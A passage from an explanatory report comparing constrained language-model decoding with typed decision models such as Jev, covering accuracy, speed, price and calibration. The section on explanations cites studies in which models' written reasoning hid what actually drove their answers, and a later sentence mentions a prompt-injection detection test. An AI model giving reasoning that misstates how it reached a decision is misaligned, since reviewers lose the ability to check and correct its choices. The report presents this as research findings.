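    "team": {"enum": ["billing", "technical", "account", "sales"]},
    "refund": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["team", "refund"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each time, before the sampling procedure picks the next token, ordinary code works out which tokens could still lead to a valid object. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this for the token $s_t$ as

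$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $V_C$ is the set of allowed tokens. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model assigned to the allowed tokens.

| Text so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{` |
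| `{"team": "` | the start of one of the four team names |
| `{"team": "billing` | `"` |
| `{"team": "billing", "refund": ` | `true` or `false` |
| `{"team": "billing", "refund": true` | `}` and then the end |

The model makes a real choice only in the second and fourth rows. Suppose that in the second row it gives 0.40 to "billing", 0.06 to "technical", 0.03 to "account" and 0.01 to "sales". It gives the other 0.50 to words such as "payments" and "finance". Then $Z_t$ is 0.50, and the rescaled probabilities are 0.80, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02.

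A finished reply always fits the schema, though its values may be wrong. The reply may also never finish, for example if it reaches a length limit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models*, tested three hosted language models with strict schemas. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost always returned a usable object, but GLM-5.3-Flash did so only 96.3% of the time on requests full of negations.

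### Whether the mask lowers accuracy

Masking can change an answer because it works on one token at a time. Suppose the model's most likely reply is "accounting", meaning the people who handle payments, but the allowed labels are "account" and "billing". The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the token "account" and 0.3 to "billing". After "account", it would continue with "ing" nine times out of ten. The mask allows "account" at the first step, rescaling its probability to 0.67, and then forbids "ing". The program receives "account" and sends the ticket to the team that handles logins.

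Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless prove that masking can't reduce the probability of the correct answer, provided the schema permits that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. At each step, masking divides the correct token's probability by $Z_t$, which is at most 1. Consistent with the theorem, the probability of "billing" in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.33, but the probability of "account" as a complete answer rises much more, from 0.06 to 0.67. Under the theorem, "accounting" is also a wrong answer because a program couldn't use it, although a person would have understood it.

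The measured effect of JSON output on accuracy varies a lot between models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates asking for JSON in the prompt from enforcing it. Asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found a similar loss in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. On simple puzzles, a strict schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the right answers given without the schema were in malformed JSON. The share of answers that were both right and usable by a program fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

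Ray's calendar test is stronger evidence that enforcing a format can reduce accuracy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned requests into calendar entries, and its JSON was valid every time even without a mask to enforce the schema. Adding the mask lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the new errors were in the meeting's length, such as 180 minutes for a request that specified 30. The mask may have blocked the field order or spacing the model would otherwise have used.

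Some of the loss in other studies comes from making a model reason inside the format. Nguyen and colleagues tested models on joining the last letters of four names. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned within a JSON field, though the result varied widely between prompts. Accuracy was 86.8% when it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer, and 89.9% when masking also forced the extracted answer to be exactly four letters. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar benefit from writing a free draft first. On school mathematics problems, the draft raised a small model's score under a strict JSON format from 15.24% to 39.0%.

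Choosing a team for a ticket takes little or no written reasoning, so these losses matter less for typed decisions. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested eleven open language models on five classification datasets without reasoning. Constrained and free replies rarely differed significantly in accuracy.

### Format, probabilities and dependence

The two approaches are nearly equivalent in format. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a choice among declared options as the simplest possible constrained grammar. Some reported benefits of decision models come from the closed list of options. Gubsky's *A model that cannot say the wrong word* (2026) describes software that used a language model to rank search results. The model sometimes invented a result's identifier or added commentary. Replacing it with a decision model ended both problems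 and cut the response time on one test to about a third. A schema listing the valid identifiers would also have ended both problems, though probably without the gain in speed.

The two differ more in the probabilities they provide. A constrained reply contains one team, and the alternatives are lost unless the program requests them. Asking the model to write down its confidence works poorly. In Cook and Song's tests, written confidence and repeated sampling had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.57 to 0.66, while confidence calculated from the model's token probabilities scored 0.74 to 0.77. This area is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

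To calculate each label's probability, Cook and Song arrange the labels as a tree in which those with the same beginning, such as "very positive" and "very negative", share a branch. They run the model along the branches and add up the logarithms of the token probabilities for each label, including the end of the answer. This also corrects the error with "accounting". The complete answers "billing" and "account" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.06, which sum to 0.36, so "billing" gets 0.30 / 0.36 = 0.83.

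Scoring every label takes many steps when the list is long. Cook and Song also tried scoring only the tokens where labels diverge, which removed 88% to 96% of the steps on the three longest lists. This shortcut would bring back the "accounting" error, because the end of "account" is a forced token. On average, though, it performed about as well as full scoring, so such cases were probably rare in their data. Both methods need access to token probabilities, which not every hosted service provides.

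The two approaches also treat several questions differently. A language model writes its fields in order, so the second answer can depend on the first:

$$p(\text{team}, \text{refund} \mid x) = p(\text{team} \mid x)\; p(\text{refund} \mid x, \text{team})$$

A language model that fills in a fixed format can use earlier fields when it writes later ones. This helps keep the answers consistent, but it can also carry a mistake in the first field into the second. Jev answers each question without access to the others.

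Li and colleagues' results suggest that this dependence can help. They turned requests to a computer network, such as a request to read the text in an image without sending it off site, into four to eight typed fields. They used Qwen3.5-4B, with the same parameters, both to read out the probabilities for each field separately and to write JSON. With four fields, the separate readout got every field right in 54% to 65% of requests, and the JSON version did so in 53% to 68%. With eight fields, the ranges were 7% to 13% for the separate readout and 21% to 30% for JSON. The prompts also differed, so dependence may not be the whole reason.

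Jev's score fell from 92–97% with four fields to 53–58% with eight, while DeepSeek still scored 90–93%. More fields mean more chances for an error, but if the new fields had been as easy for Jev as the old ones, it would have scored roughly 0.95², or 90%. The new fields must therefore have been harder for it.

### Speed

In the launch post, Almeida gave response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev and 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models. The post called Jev "40x-200x faster" at the same level of intelligence on suitable questions. Critics on the forum Hacker News objected that comparing Jev with general-purpose generation is misleading. A language model that reasons for minutes is doing much more than picking a team. By Almeida's own figures, the fastest language model response took only six times as long as Jev's slowest.

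Li and colleagues made a closer comparison in September 2026. Their hosted language models wrote short JSON objects with reasoning switched off, except GLM, which used its lowest reasoning setting. The table gives median times in seconds. The last two columns show the two uses of Qwen3.5-4B, both run on the same graphics processor.

| Task | Jev | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.5-4B, readout | Qwen3.5-4B, JSON |
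|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fields, short request | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Eight fields | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 1.52 |
| Eight requests in one message | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.17 |
| Four fields, 16,384 tokens of input | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.55 |

Across 33 test conditions, Jev was 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast as the fastest language model and up to about 13 times as fast as the slowest, Qwen3.8-Flash.

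The two Qwen columns use identical parameters and hardware, so the difference in speed comes from how each version produces its answer. Reading out the answer was 6 times as fast as writing it for four fields and 11 times as fast for eight, because every extra field means more tokens to write. With a very long input it was only 1.3 times as fast, because both versions spend most of their time processing the input, which a decision model can't avoid.

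Other measurements also fall far short of a 40-fold speedup. Jevals recorded median times of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a study of hate-speech moderation, Jev took less than half as long as OpenAI's Luna and a quarter as long as its Sol. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports 1.24 seconds for Jev and 1.60 seconds for Gemini-3.5-Flash on legal contracts with 17 questions each. Gemini was faster when the researchers asked for a single answer.

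Distance from the server also affects response time. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports a median of 138 milliseconds for Jev. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) measured 282 milliseconds from a data center in Finland, with the model's computation taking at most 62 of those. An older language model on a local graphics processor scored the same lists of sentences in 27 milliseconds.

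A modest difference in speed can decide whether a busy system works. Li and colleagues' system made up to four calls at a time, so it could handle about 15 requests per second at 0.27 seconds per call, but only about 6 at 0.65 seconds. When requests arrive faster than the system can handle them, a queue builds up and almost every request misses its deadline. At some of the loads they tested, Jev handled 91% to 95% of requests correctly and on time, while the language models handled fewer than 10%. Much of Jev's advantage disappeared when requests repeated word for word, because the system could then reuse stored answers from any model.

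### Price

TypeSafe AI charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Almeida put the price of language models at $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens, with output about five times as expensive. According to the post, the company can't prove that its price isn't subsidised.

How much a customer saves with Jev depends on which language model they would otherwise use. Jevals measured $0.029 to $0.043 per thousand decisions for Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 for language models, so the cheapest language model cost less than Jev. In Li and colleagues' four-field tests, Jev's fee per correct decision was 60% to 81% below DeepSeek's, but on short requests it was only 4% below Qwen3.8-Flash's. Jev's fee also grows with the number of options, and with 64 or more, Jev cost more per correct decision than DeepSeek.

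Asking more questions adds cost even when it adds little time. When *To Jev or Not?* split each moderation rule into several questions, Jev's cost rose by 64% on one dataset and 139% on another, while its median response time rose by no more than 9%. Among hosted decision models, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports a cost per thousand situations of $0.13 for Jev and $0.29 for OpenAI's Decisions API.

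An open model can be cheaper than Jev if it is used heavily. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* estimates that one small open model costs $0.0020 per thousand decisions, compared with $0.0079 for Jev. But according to the neuroprosthesis study, renting a dedicated graphics processor for one person's speech device would cost $43.68 a day, while Jev would cost about 7 cents per thousand sentences.

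### What a decision model gives up

A decision model can't write a reply to a customer, ask a clarifying question or return an answer that the programmer didn't foresee. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, gives the example of asking whether it will rain today. A language model can point out that it doesn't know where the user is, but Jev can only return a probability, and nothing in the output shows that the location was missing.

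It also can't work through a problem in writing. Gan and colleagues tested this with chains of statements. In one, Omar is honest, Bert vouches for Omar, and Ben calls Bert a liar. The model has to work out whether the last speaker, Ben, is telling the truth. Jev was right every time with one step, 62.5% of the time with three, and no more often than chance with six or more.

Rao's main objection is that a decision model doesn't give reasons for its decisions. Suppose a customer complains that the program refused a refund. If a language model had written "the second payment is a renewal, so this isn't a duplicate", a reviewer could compare that sentence with the records and find the mistake. A decision model would return only a probability, such as 0.12, with no reasoning for the reviewer to check. Rao concludes that developers must do more of the reasoning themselves, by putting all the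 relevant information into the state in advance.

Asking smaller questions can make up for some of the missing explanation. A program might ask separately whether the customer mentions two payments, whether they ask for a refund and whether they refer to a renewal, and log all three probabilities. Ordinary code then combines them, so a reviewer can see which answer led to the refusal. The log still doesn't explain why the model got that answer wrong, and it covers only the questions the programmer thought to ask.

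The code must also use those answers. In the `git push` example from Jevals, Jev gave 0.91 to the possibility that the command would overwrite other people's work, but it chose between asking and blocking without access to that number. The 0.91 is useful information about the command, but it doesn't explain Jev's choice.

Another reply is that written reasoning may not describe how a model reached its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right option was always A. Language models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in prompts and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used one. This weakens reasoning text as evidence of what caused a decision, but the text is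 still useful because a reviewer can catch a false statement about a renewal by checking the records.

A reviewer can also test what a decision depended on by changing the input. *StartLux-Decision* reports that when a sentence or paragraph supporting the right answer was removed, its models' probability for that answer fell in 90% to 97% of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed that probability by less than 0.015 on average. The same test works on a single disputed decision and takes only a few more calls.

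### SanSi: running the layers again

Some decision models recover part of the lost deliberation without writing anything. SanSi, from Gan and colleagues, sends each input through the same 24 layers up to eight times. If $F$ is the stack of layers, $N$ a normalisation step and $h_0$ the initial vectors, then after loop $t$ the vectors are

$$h_t = N(F(h_{t-1}))$$

A small readout turns the vectors into option probabilities after every loop. Training scores these probabilities after each of the eight loops, so the program can stop after any of them. In one example, the model judges the statement "Some streets are dustless", given that no road is dustless and some streets are roads. It gives 0.83 to "true" after one loop, but 0.97 to "unknown" after eight. "Unknown" is correct because the premises don't determine whether streets that aren't roads are dustless.

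On 10,027 test decisions, accuracy was 58.4% after one loop, 66.9% after two, 70.4% after three and 72.0% after eight. A similar model without loops, trained the same way, also reached 58.4%. Looping added 3.1 points on simple classification and 15.1 on multi-step reasoning.

Eight loops take 7.7 times as much computation as one. A single-pass model with three times as many parameters reached 73.8% with 2.4 times the computation, so enlarging the model raises average accuracy with less computation than looping does. Looping mainly saves memory, and it helps with long chains. On chains of 9 to 16 statements, longer than any in training, SanSi was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the larger model.

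Running more loops doesn't reliably reveal mistakes, because confidence rose on wrong answers as well as right ones. Calibration was best after the third loop. Averaging the probabilities from all eight loops cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044 without extra computation. The method also needs a language model trained to loop from the start. Gan and colleagues found no gain from adding loops to a model trained without them.

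### StartLux-Decision: reasoning only when unsure

*StartLux-Decision* presents models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters in two versions. Instant always answers in one pass. AutoThink also starts with one pass and returns the result if the top probability is at least 0.9. Otherwise it writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and reads the probabilities again. If $p_0$ is the first distribution and $p_1$ the second, the final answer is

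$$p = 0.25\,p_0 + 0.75\,p_1$$

In one example, a data export policy normally sends cases under legal hold to a human reviewer, but that rule doesn't apply to exports of fewer than 100 records, and another rule approves small exports from people who rarely make them. The request was for 8 records. In one pass, the 27-billion-parameter model gave 0.567 to "escalate" and 0.408 to "approve". It then wrote 159 tokens working through the rules, found the exception, and on the second reading gave 0.995 to "approve". The weighted average for "approve" is 0.25 × 0.408 + 0.75 × 0.995 = 0.848, so the program approves the export.

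The developers tested this on DecisionPivot, their own benchmark of 7,800 decisions that mostly require calculation or careful rule-following. The largest AutoThink model answered 39% of them directly, with 96% accuracy. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%. It corrected 1,783 answers and made 94 correct ones wrong. Most of the questions come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail. AutoThink got both right in 86.9% of pairs, Instant in 75.4% and Jev in 31.0%. GLM-5.3, a language model that reasons in writing, did so in 82.2%.

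Reasoning helps only a little on more ordinary decisions, adding 2.5 points to the largest model's accuracy and 1.0 to the 9-billion-parameter model's on examples like those in the training data. It also takes longer, because the model has to write out its reasoning token by token. Without reasoning, the largest model only has to read the prompt once, which takes just under 0.1 seconds for 1,024 tokens.

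Training for quick decisions had also damaged the models' ability to reason. When prompted to reason, the 9-billion-parameter version reached the length limit about 70% of the time. Training on examples of good reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with a length penalty, mostly repaired this. The reinforcement learning alone raised the share of reasoning texts that finished from 45.9% to 93.9% and cut their average length from 2,494 tokens to 868.

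AutoThink's reasoning gives a reviewer only a partial record. A quarter of the final probability comes from the first reading, which the reasoning doesn't cover, and decisions above the 0.9 threshold, including the model's most confident mistakes, have no written reasoning.

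## How often the answers are right

One of the broadest tests of Jev comes from the University of Bonn. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) turned 37 public datasets into typed questions and sent them to version 1.13.0 of the model. The test took 346,009 requests, a little over five hours and $9.15.

For each dataset, the researchers wrote one template containing the question and descriptions of the options. They tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data and did not change it after that. They gave Jev no worked examples. Different wording might have raised or lowered any of the scores.

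The researchers put the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. They used the next-token readout, so neither model wrote any reasoning.

### Results by kind of task

| Task | Measure | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | Accuracy | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| School science questions | Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
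| What does the user want? (151 options) | Accuracy | 89.5% | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| What does the bank customer want? (77 options) | Accuracy | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Does a document support a claim? | Balanced accuracy | 78.6% | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (18 languages, 16 of them African) | Accuracy | 64.0% | 63.6% | 51.5% |
| Which emotion does a message express? | Accuracy | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |
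| Is a clause in German consumer terms void? | F1 | 0.204 | 0.000 | 0.066 |
| How good is an AI's reply? | Rank correlation | 0.412 | 0.443 | 0.385 |

Jev did best when the gist of a short English text was enough to answer the question. It scored between 95% and 99% on several datasets covering sentiment, everyday common sense and school science.

The test with 151 options includes one for requests that fit none of the other 150. Jev chose it for 77.6% of such requests and wrongly assigned one of the other intents to the remaining 22.4%. Checking claims against documents was harder. Jev's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, ranged from 59.8% to 90.6% across eleven sources of claims. Guessing would score 50%.

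The German clauses were the hardest. Only about 37 of the 755 are void, so a program that flagged every clause would have an F1 score of about 0.09. Compared with that, 0.204 is poor. Qwen flagged none. Deciding whether a clause is void takes knowledge of German law that isn't in the clause.

Accuracy also depended heavily on language. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, where guessing would score 25%, Jev's median score was 91.1%. It scored 97.2% in English but only 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. On a topic test with seven options, it scored close to chance in Santali written in its own script.

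The rank correlation in the last row is 1 when the model puts items in the same order as human raters, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.851 for five levels of sentiment, even though Jev matched the exact level only 57.9% of the time, so most of its errors must have been small. It was much lower for judgments of AI-written replies, at 0.399 for helpfulness and 0.369 for correctness.

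Overall, Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. It beat Gemma on all 37. To see which gaps could be luck, Deußer and colleagues redrew the examples at random 500 times and computed a 95% interval for each score. On eleven datasets, Jev's interval lies entirely above Qwen's. Judging by the scores and the number of examples, these are the German clauses and the following ten:

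| Dataset | What it tests | Jev's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Working out what an ambiguous word refers to | 15.1 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in English | 10.1 |
| Belebele | Reading in 122 language varieties | 8.9 |
| BIG-bench | A mixture of 93 tasks | 6.4 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about medical abstracts | 5.5 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic language | 4.6 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 4.5 |
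| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 3.7 |
| AG News | News topics | 1.8 |
| SIB-200 | Topics in 205 languages | 1.5 |

The other 16 leads are within the error bars, and so are all of Qwen's. The comparison may favor Jev slightly, because the researchers wrote the templates for it and did not let the open models reason in writing, which would probably have raised their scores. The comparison also leaves out classifiers fine-tuned for a single task, which often beat Jev.

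### Confidence and thresholds

Jev's calibration error on Choice questions was 0.028 when the researchers pooled all the answers. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, which made the error look smaller. With equal weight for each of the 22 datasets, the error was 0.061, and on the emotion dataset it was 0.279. Averaged over every dataset with a Choice or yes/no question, the error was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen, so Jev's calibration training gave no clear advantage over Qwen's next-token probabilities here.

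The confidence values are still useful for deciding which cases to pass to a person. On the bank queries, Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall, but 96.3% of the time on the half it was most confident about. It was right about 63% of the time on the other half, which a bank would want its staff to handle. Qwen was right 94.5% of the time on its most confident half.

A threshold of 0.5 was often wrong for yes/no questions. When a request contained a single yes/no question, Jev's probabilities were a little too low. In a test for prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack an AI system), every message it flagged was a real injection, but it missed half of them. When a request asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, the probabilities were far too high, averaging 0.209 when the true share of yes answers was 0.041. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't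 take into account that a message rarely expresses more than one or two of 28 emotions.

Choosing the thresholds on 1,000 training examples fixed much of this. UNFAIR-ToS asks whether a sentence from online terms of service contains any of eight kinds of unfair clause. With separate thresholds for the eight questions, Jev's F1 score rose from 0.50 to 0.75. For the 28 emotions, the median best threshold was 0.86. Tuning didn't help with the German clauses, because Jev's probabilities for void and valid clauses overlapped too much for any threshold to work well.

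### Did Jev memorise the exam?

Jev's results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, look suspicious. TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and the model can't work through a calculation in writing. Yet it answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions correctly, compared with 91.3% of the rest. Qwen and Gemma both did worse on the calculation-heavy questions, with Qwen scoring 74.7% on them and 83.0% on the rest. Jev also did worse on such questions in C-Eval, a similar collection in Chinese.

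Deußer and colleagues tested for two simple kinds of memorisation. First, they moved every option to a different letter, which would lower the accuracy of a model that had learned "question 12 is C". Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. When they instead removed the question and showed only the subject and the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to chance, so the options alone don't reveal the answers.

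Neither test can detect a model that has learned which answer text belongs to which question. Changing the numbers in the problems would reveal one, but the researchers left that for later work. They consider exposure to MMLU in training the most plausible explanation, and they also advise caution about other long-established English benchmarks. Several of Jev's clearest leads over Qwen are on such benchmarks.

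### Choosing every action in a game

Deußer and colleagues also used Jev as an agent. At each step, software described the situation and listed the legal actions, Jev assigned a probability to each, and the software carried out the most probable one.

| Game | Goal | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Reference player | Jev's repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks described in text | 35.1% | 54.5% | 90.3% | 44.7% |
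| TextWorld | Find a coin or an object, or cook a meal | 42.2% | 51.1% | 100% | 40.6% |
| BabyAI-Text | Carry out an instruction on a grid | 20.8% | 16.8% | 100% | 74.0% |
| Blackjack | Beat the dealer | 42.6% | 41.2% | 44.0% | 0% |
| FrozenLake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 13.4% | 9.4% | 74.8% | not reported |

The percentages for the players are shares of games won or completed. The last column counts steps where both the action and its result were the same as in one of the previous two steps. The reference players for TextWorld and BabyAI-Text have access to the locations of hidden things, so no model could be expected to match them.

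In blackjack, Jev chose the best action in 90% of its decisions, though luck decides most hands. When its top probability was at least 0.9, it was right 99.9% of the time.

In the text games, Jev kept repeating actions that did nothing. The request in BabyAI-Text contains only the last three observations and the two actions between them. If the agent walks into a ball, the observation stays the same. After a few such steps, the request is identical to the one before, so the answer is the same, and the agent keeps walking into the ball until its time runs out. Of 21,764 steps, only 2,497 needed a new request. Jev agreed with the reference player 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, but only 7% of the time from the seventh step on, which is worse than picking at random.

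A longer memory doesn't stop Jev from repeating actions. In ALFWorld, every request lists all the earlier commands and their results, but in 21 of the 134 games Jev still repeated an action with the same result at least ten times in a row. When the researchers added a published prompt with a warning against repeating an action if nothing changes, success in BabyAI-Text rose only to 25.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

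Jev can often answer questions about the history correctly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* paired the choice of action with factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded. When Jev chose a wrong action, it usually still answered these questions correctly. On ALFWorld, supplying blocks of such facts gained at most 5 points, while stating the next subgoal gained 16. Working out what to do next from the facts therefore seems harder than reading them.

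A program that uses a one-step decider as an agent should track progress and plan in ordinary code. It can list the places already searched, remove failed actions from the options, and set the next subgoal. The weakness isn't specific to Jev, since Qwen repeated 89% of its steps in BabyAI-Text when it had to choose in one pass.

These games don't reward speed, which is one of Jev's main advantages. *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark with 138 environments, rewards it in driving, flying and action games, where the game keeps running for as long as the model typically takes to answer.

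### Police crash reports

Company data is less likely than a public benchmark to have been in a model's training set, but is often hard to check. TypeSafe AI published figures from a customer, the payroll company Deel, in which accuracy at matching questions to approved answers rose from 70% with a language model to 97% with Jev. Rahimi and colleagues report that the data, sample size and name of the language model are undocumented.

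A study of Texas crash reports is much better documented. For each crash, police officers fill in a form and write a short account, which may mention things the form has no box for. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, sent Jev 195,857 of these accounts with 27 questions each, such as whether a driver was using a phone. This cost $30.22. The questions took up about 3,450 tokens of each request and the account only 89, so a longer account would have added little to the cost.

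Three people with graduate training in transport safety then read 400 of the accounts and answered the yes/no questions without seeing Jev's answers. Their 2,416 usable judgments served as the answer key.

| | Flags that were right | Cases found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 90.2% | 91.5% | 0.908 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95.9% | 97.6% | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 81.4% | 0.885 |

The gap between Jev and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. Both language models were allowed to reason before answering. Rafe and Das estimate that a mid-priced language model would cost about 50 times as much as Jev.

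Jev's scores varied widely between questions. It scored 0.99 for animals on the road and 0.95 for phone use, but 0.52 for driving the wrong way and 0.45 for people not wearing a seat belt. Only 29% of its seat-belt flags were right, though the seat-belt score is based on just five true cases. It missed almost half of the vehicle defects. At least one of the language models did well on three of Jev's four weakest questions, so the text contained the information needed to answer those three.

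The wording of a question also affected the answers. Jev had been marking police chases as aggressive driving. After Rafe and Das added a sentence to exclude police chases, it flagged one of 13 accounts that mentioned a pursuit, down from four.

Jev's probabilities were too high to give accurate counts. They averaged 4.8%, while the human coders' answers implied a rate of 2.7%. Jev rounds to two decimals and never returned a value below 0.01, which explains part of the difference. For example, it flagged a pregnancy in about 0.12% of accounts, but its probabilities for that question averaged 1.18%, mostly because it gave 0.01 to accounts that don't mention one. Fitting a simple correction to half of the labelled accounts cut the calibration error on the other half from 0.023 to 0.007.

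The human coders' answers also show that the police form can be a misleading answer key. On whether drugs were involved, the kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.96 between Jev and the coders but 0.48 between Jev and the form. Officers often mention something in the account but leave the corresponding box on the form empty. Officers attribute 732 injury or fatal crashes a year to phone use on the form, and the accounts add an estimated 1,334. Coders confirmed 90% of the phone flags that appeared only in the accounts, but just 15% of the seat-belt flags that appeared only there.

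### Two decisions in a wireless network

Rahimi and colleagues gave Jev two tasks from the control of mobile networks, with 30 cases each.

In one test, a receiver has eight antennas but can use only two, and the model must choose which of the 28 possible pairs carries the most data. Its input is a table of numbers describing the radio channel. Jev's choices lost an average of 20.2% of the best possible capacity, while a simple rule based on signal strength lost 9.5%. The language model GPT-Sol lost nothing but took 12.9 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for Jev.

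The other task starts with a sentence from the network's operator about which services matter most. The model divides 100 blocks of radio capacity among three services in steps of 20, which gives 21 options. Each division is scored with a penalty, which is 0 for the best possible division. Jev scored 0.131, Qwen 0.134 and GPT-Sol 0.145. These scores are too close to rank the models on so few cases, but Jev answered more than 3.5 times as fast. All three clearly beat a rule based only on network load, because the rule couldn't use the operator's sentence.

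A faster answer doesn't always help the whole system much. In another group's test, which Rahimi and colleagues include, Jev interpreted requests for an image-reading service faster than the language model DeepSeek did. The service completed 459 of 1,080 requests correctly and on time with Jev, and 463 with DeepSeek.

### What the easier tasks have in common

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) proposes that Jev succeeds when it can judge the right option from information in the input. The number of options doesn't explain the difference in results between the antenna task and the capacity task, because both have about the same number. In simple games where two players each pick an action and a table gives the payoffs, Jev chose the best reply 98% of the time when it was told the opponent's action. It also solved the well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a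 ball, choosing $0.05 over the intuitive but wrong $0.10, though the puzzle may have been in its training data.

The strongest support comes from an experiment in which Deußer and colleagues changed only the information in the request. On FrozenLake, a move can slip to either side, so the safest route often leads along a wall and away from the goal. Jev almost never moved away from the goal. The researchers took 500 positions and asked for the best move in several ways:

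| What the request contained | Best move chosen | Best move chosen when it led away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the map | 32.0% | 0% |
| Also advice to prefer moves that can't slip into a hole | 37.0% | 9.8% |
| The squares where each move could land, with their probabilities | 62.4% | 61.5% |

Advice on strategy made little difference, because Jev still had to work out where each move could lead. When code worked this out instead and wrote the results into the options, accuracy nearly doubled.

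Medical questions follow a similar pattern in *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), which compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol. On questions about a research abstract included in the request, Jev scored 78.4% and GPT-6 Sol 78.2%. On exam questions, which depend more on knowledge from outside the text, Jev scored 74.8% and GPT-6 Sol 82.7%. The gap was widest on difficult diagnoses, where Jev scored 59.8% and GPT-6 Sol 82.4%. GPT-6 Sol still scored 79.2% on the diagnoses with its reasoning switched off, so Jev's inability to reason in writing explains little of that gap. Jev may know less medicine, or be worse at combining many findings.

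Written reasoning seems to matter more when a model has to check whether an answer is correct. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 decision models as judges of AI-written replies. The best of them matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning at picking the better of two replies. They were worse than reasoning models at judging correctness, but the gap closed when they were given a correct answer to compare against. The judge could then compare two texts instead of solving the problem itself.

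Models also do better when people agree on the labels and one of the options is right. The emotion dataset took its labels from hashtags, which are unreliable, and no model reached 60% on it. An "I don't know" option doesn't always catch questions with no answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's exam included 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev chose "I don't know" for 10 of them and "none of the above" for 38, and gave a medical answer to the other 52.

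## Whether the stated probabilities can be relied on

The refund program goes ahead whenever the model's probability reaches 0.9. If the model is overconfident, the program will make more mistakes than the programmer expected, and accuracy figures don't measure overconfidence.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin with the truth. For bin $b$, let $n_b$ be the number of answers, $\text{conf}_b$ their average stated confidence and $\text{acc}_b$ the share that were right. With $N$ answers in total, the expected calibration error is

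$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here is the calculation for 1,000 imaginary tickets that a model has assigned to teams:

| Confidence | Tickets | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
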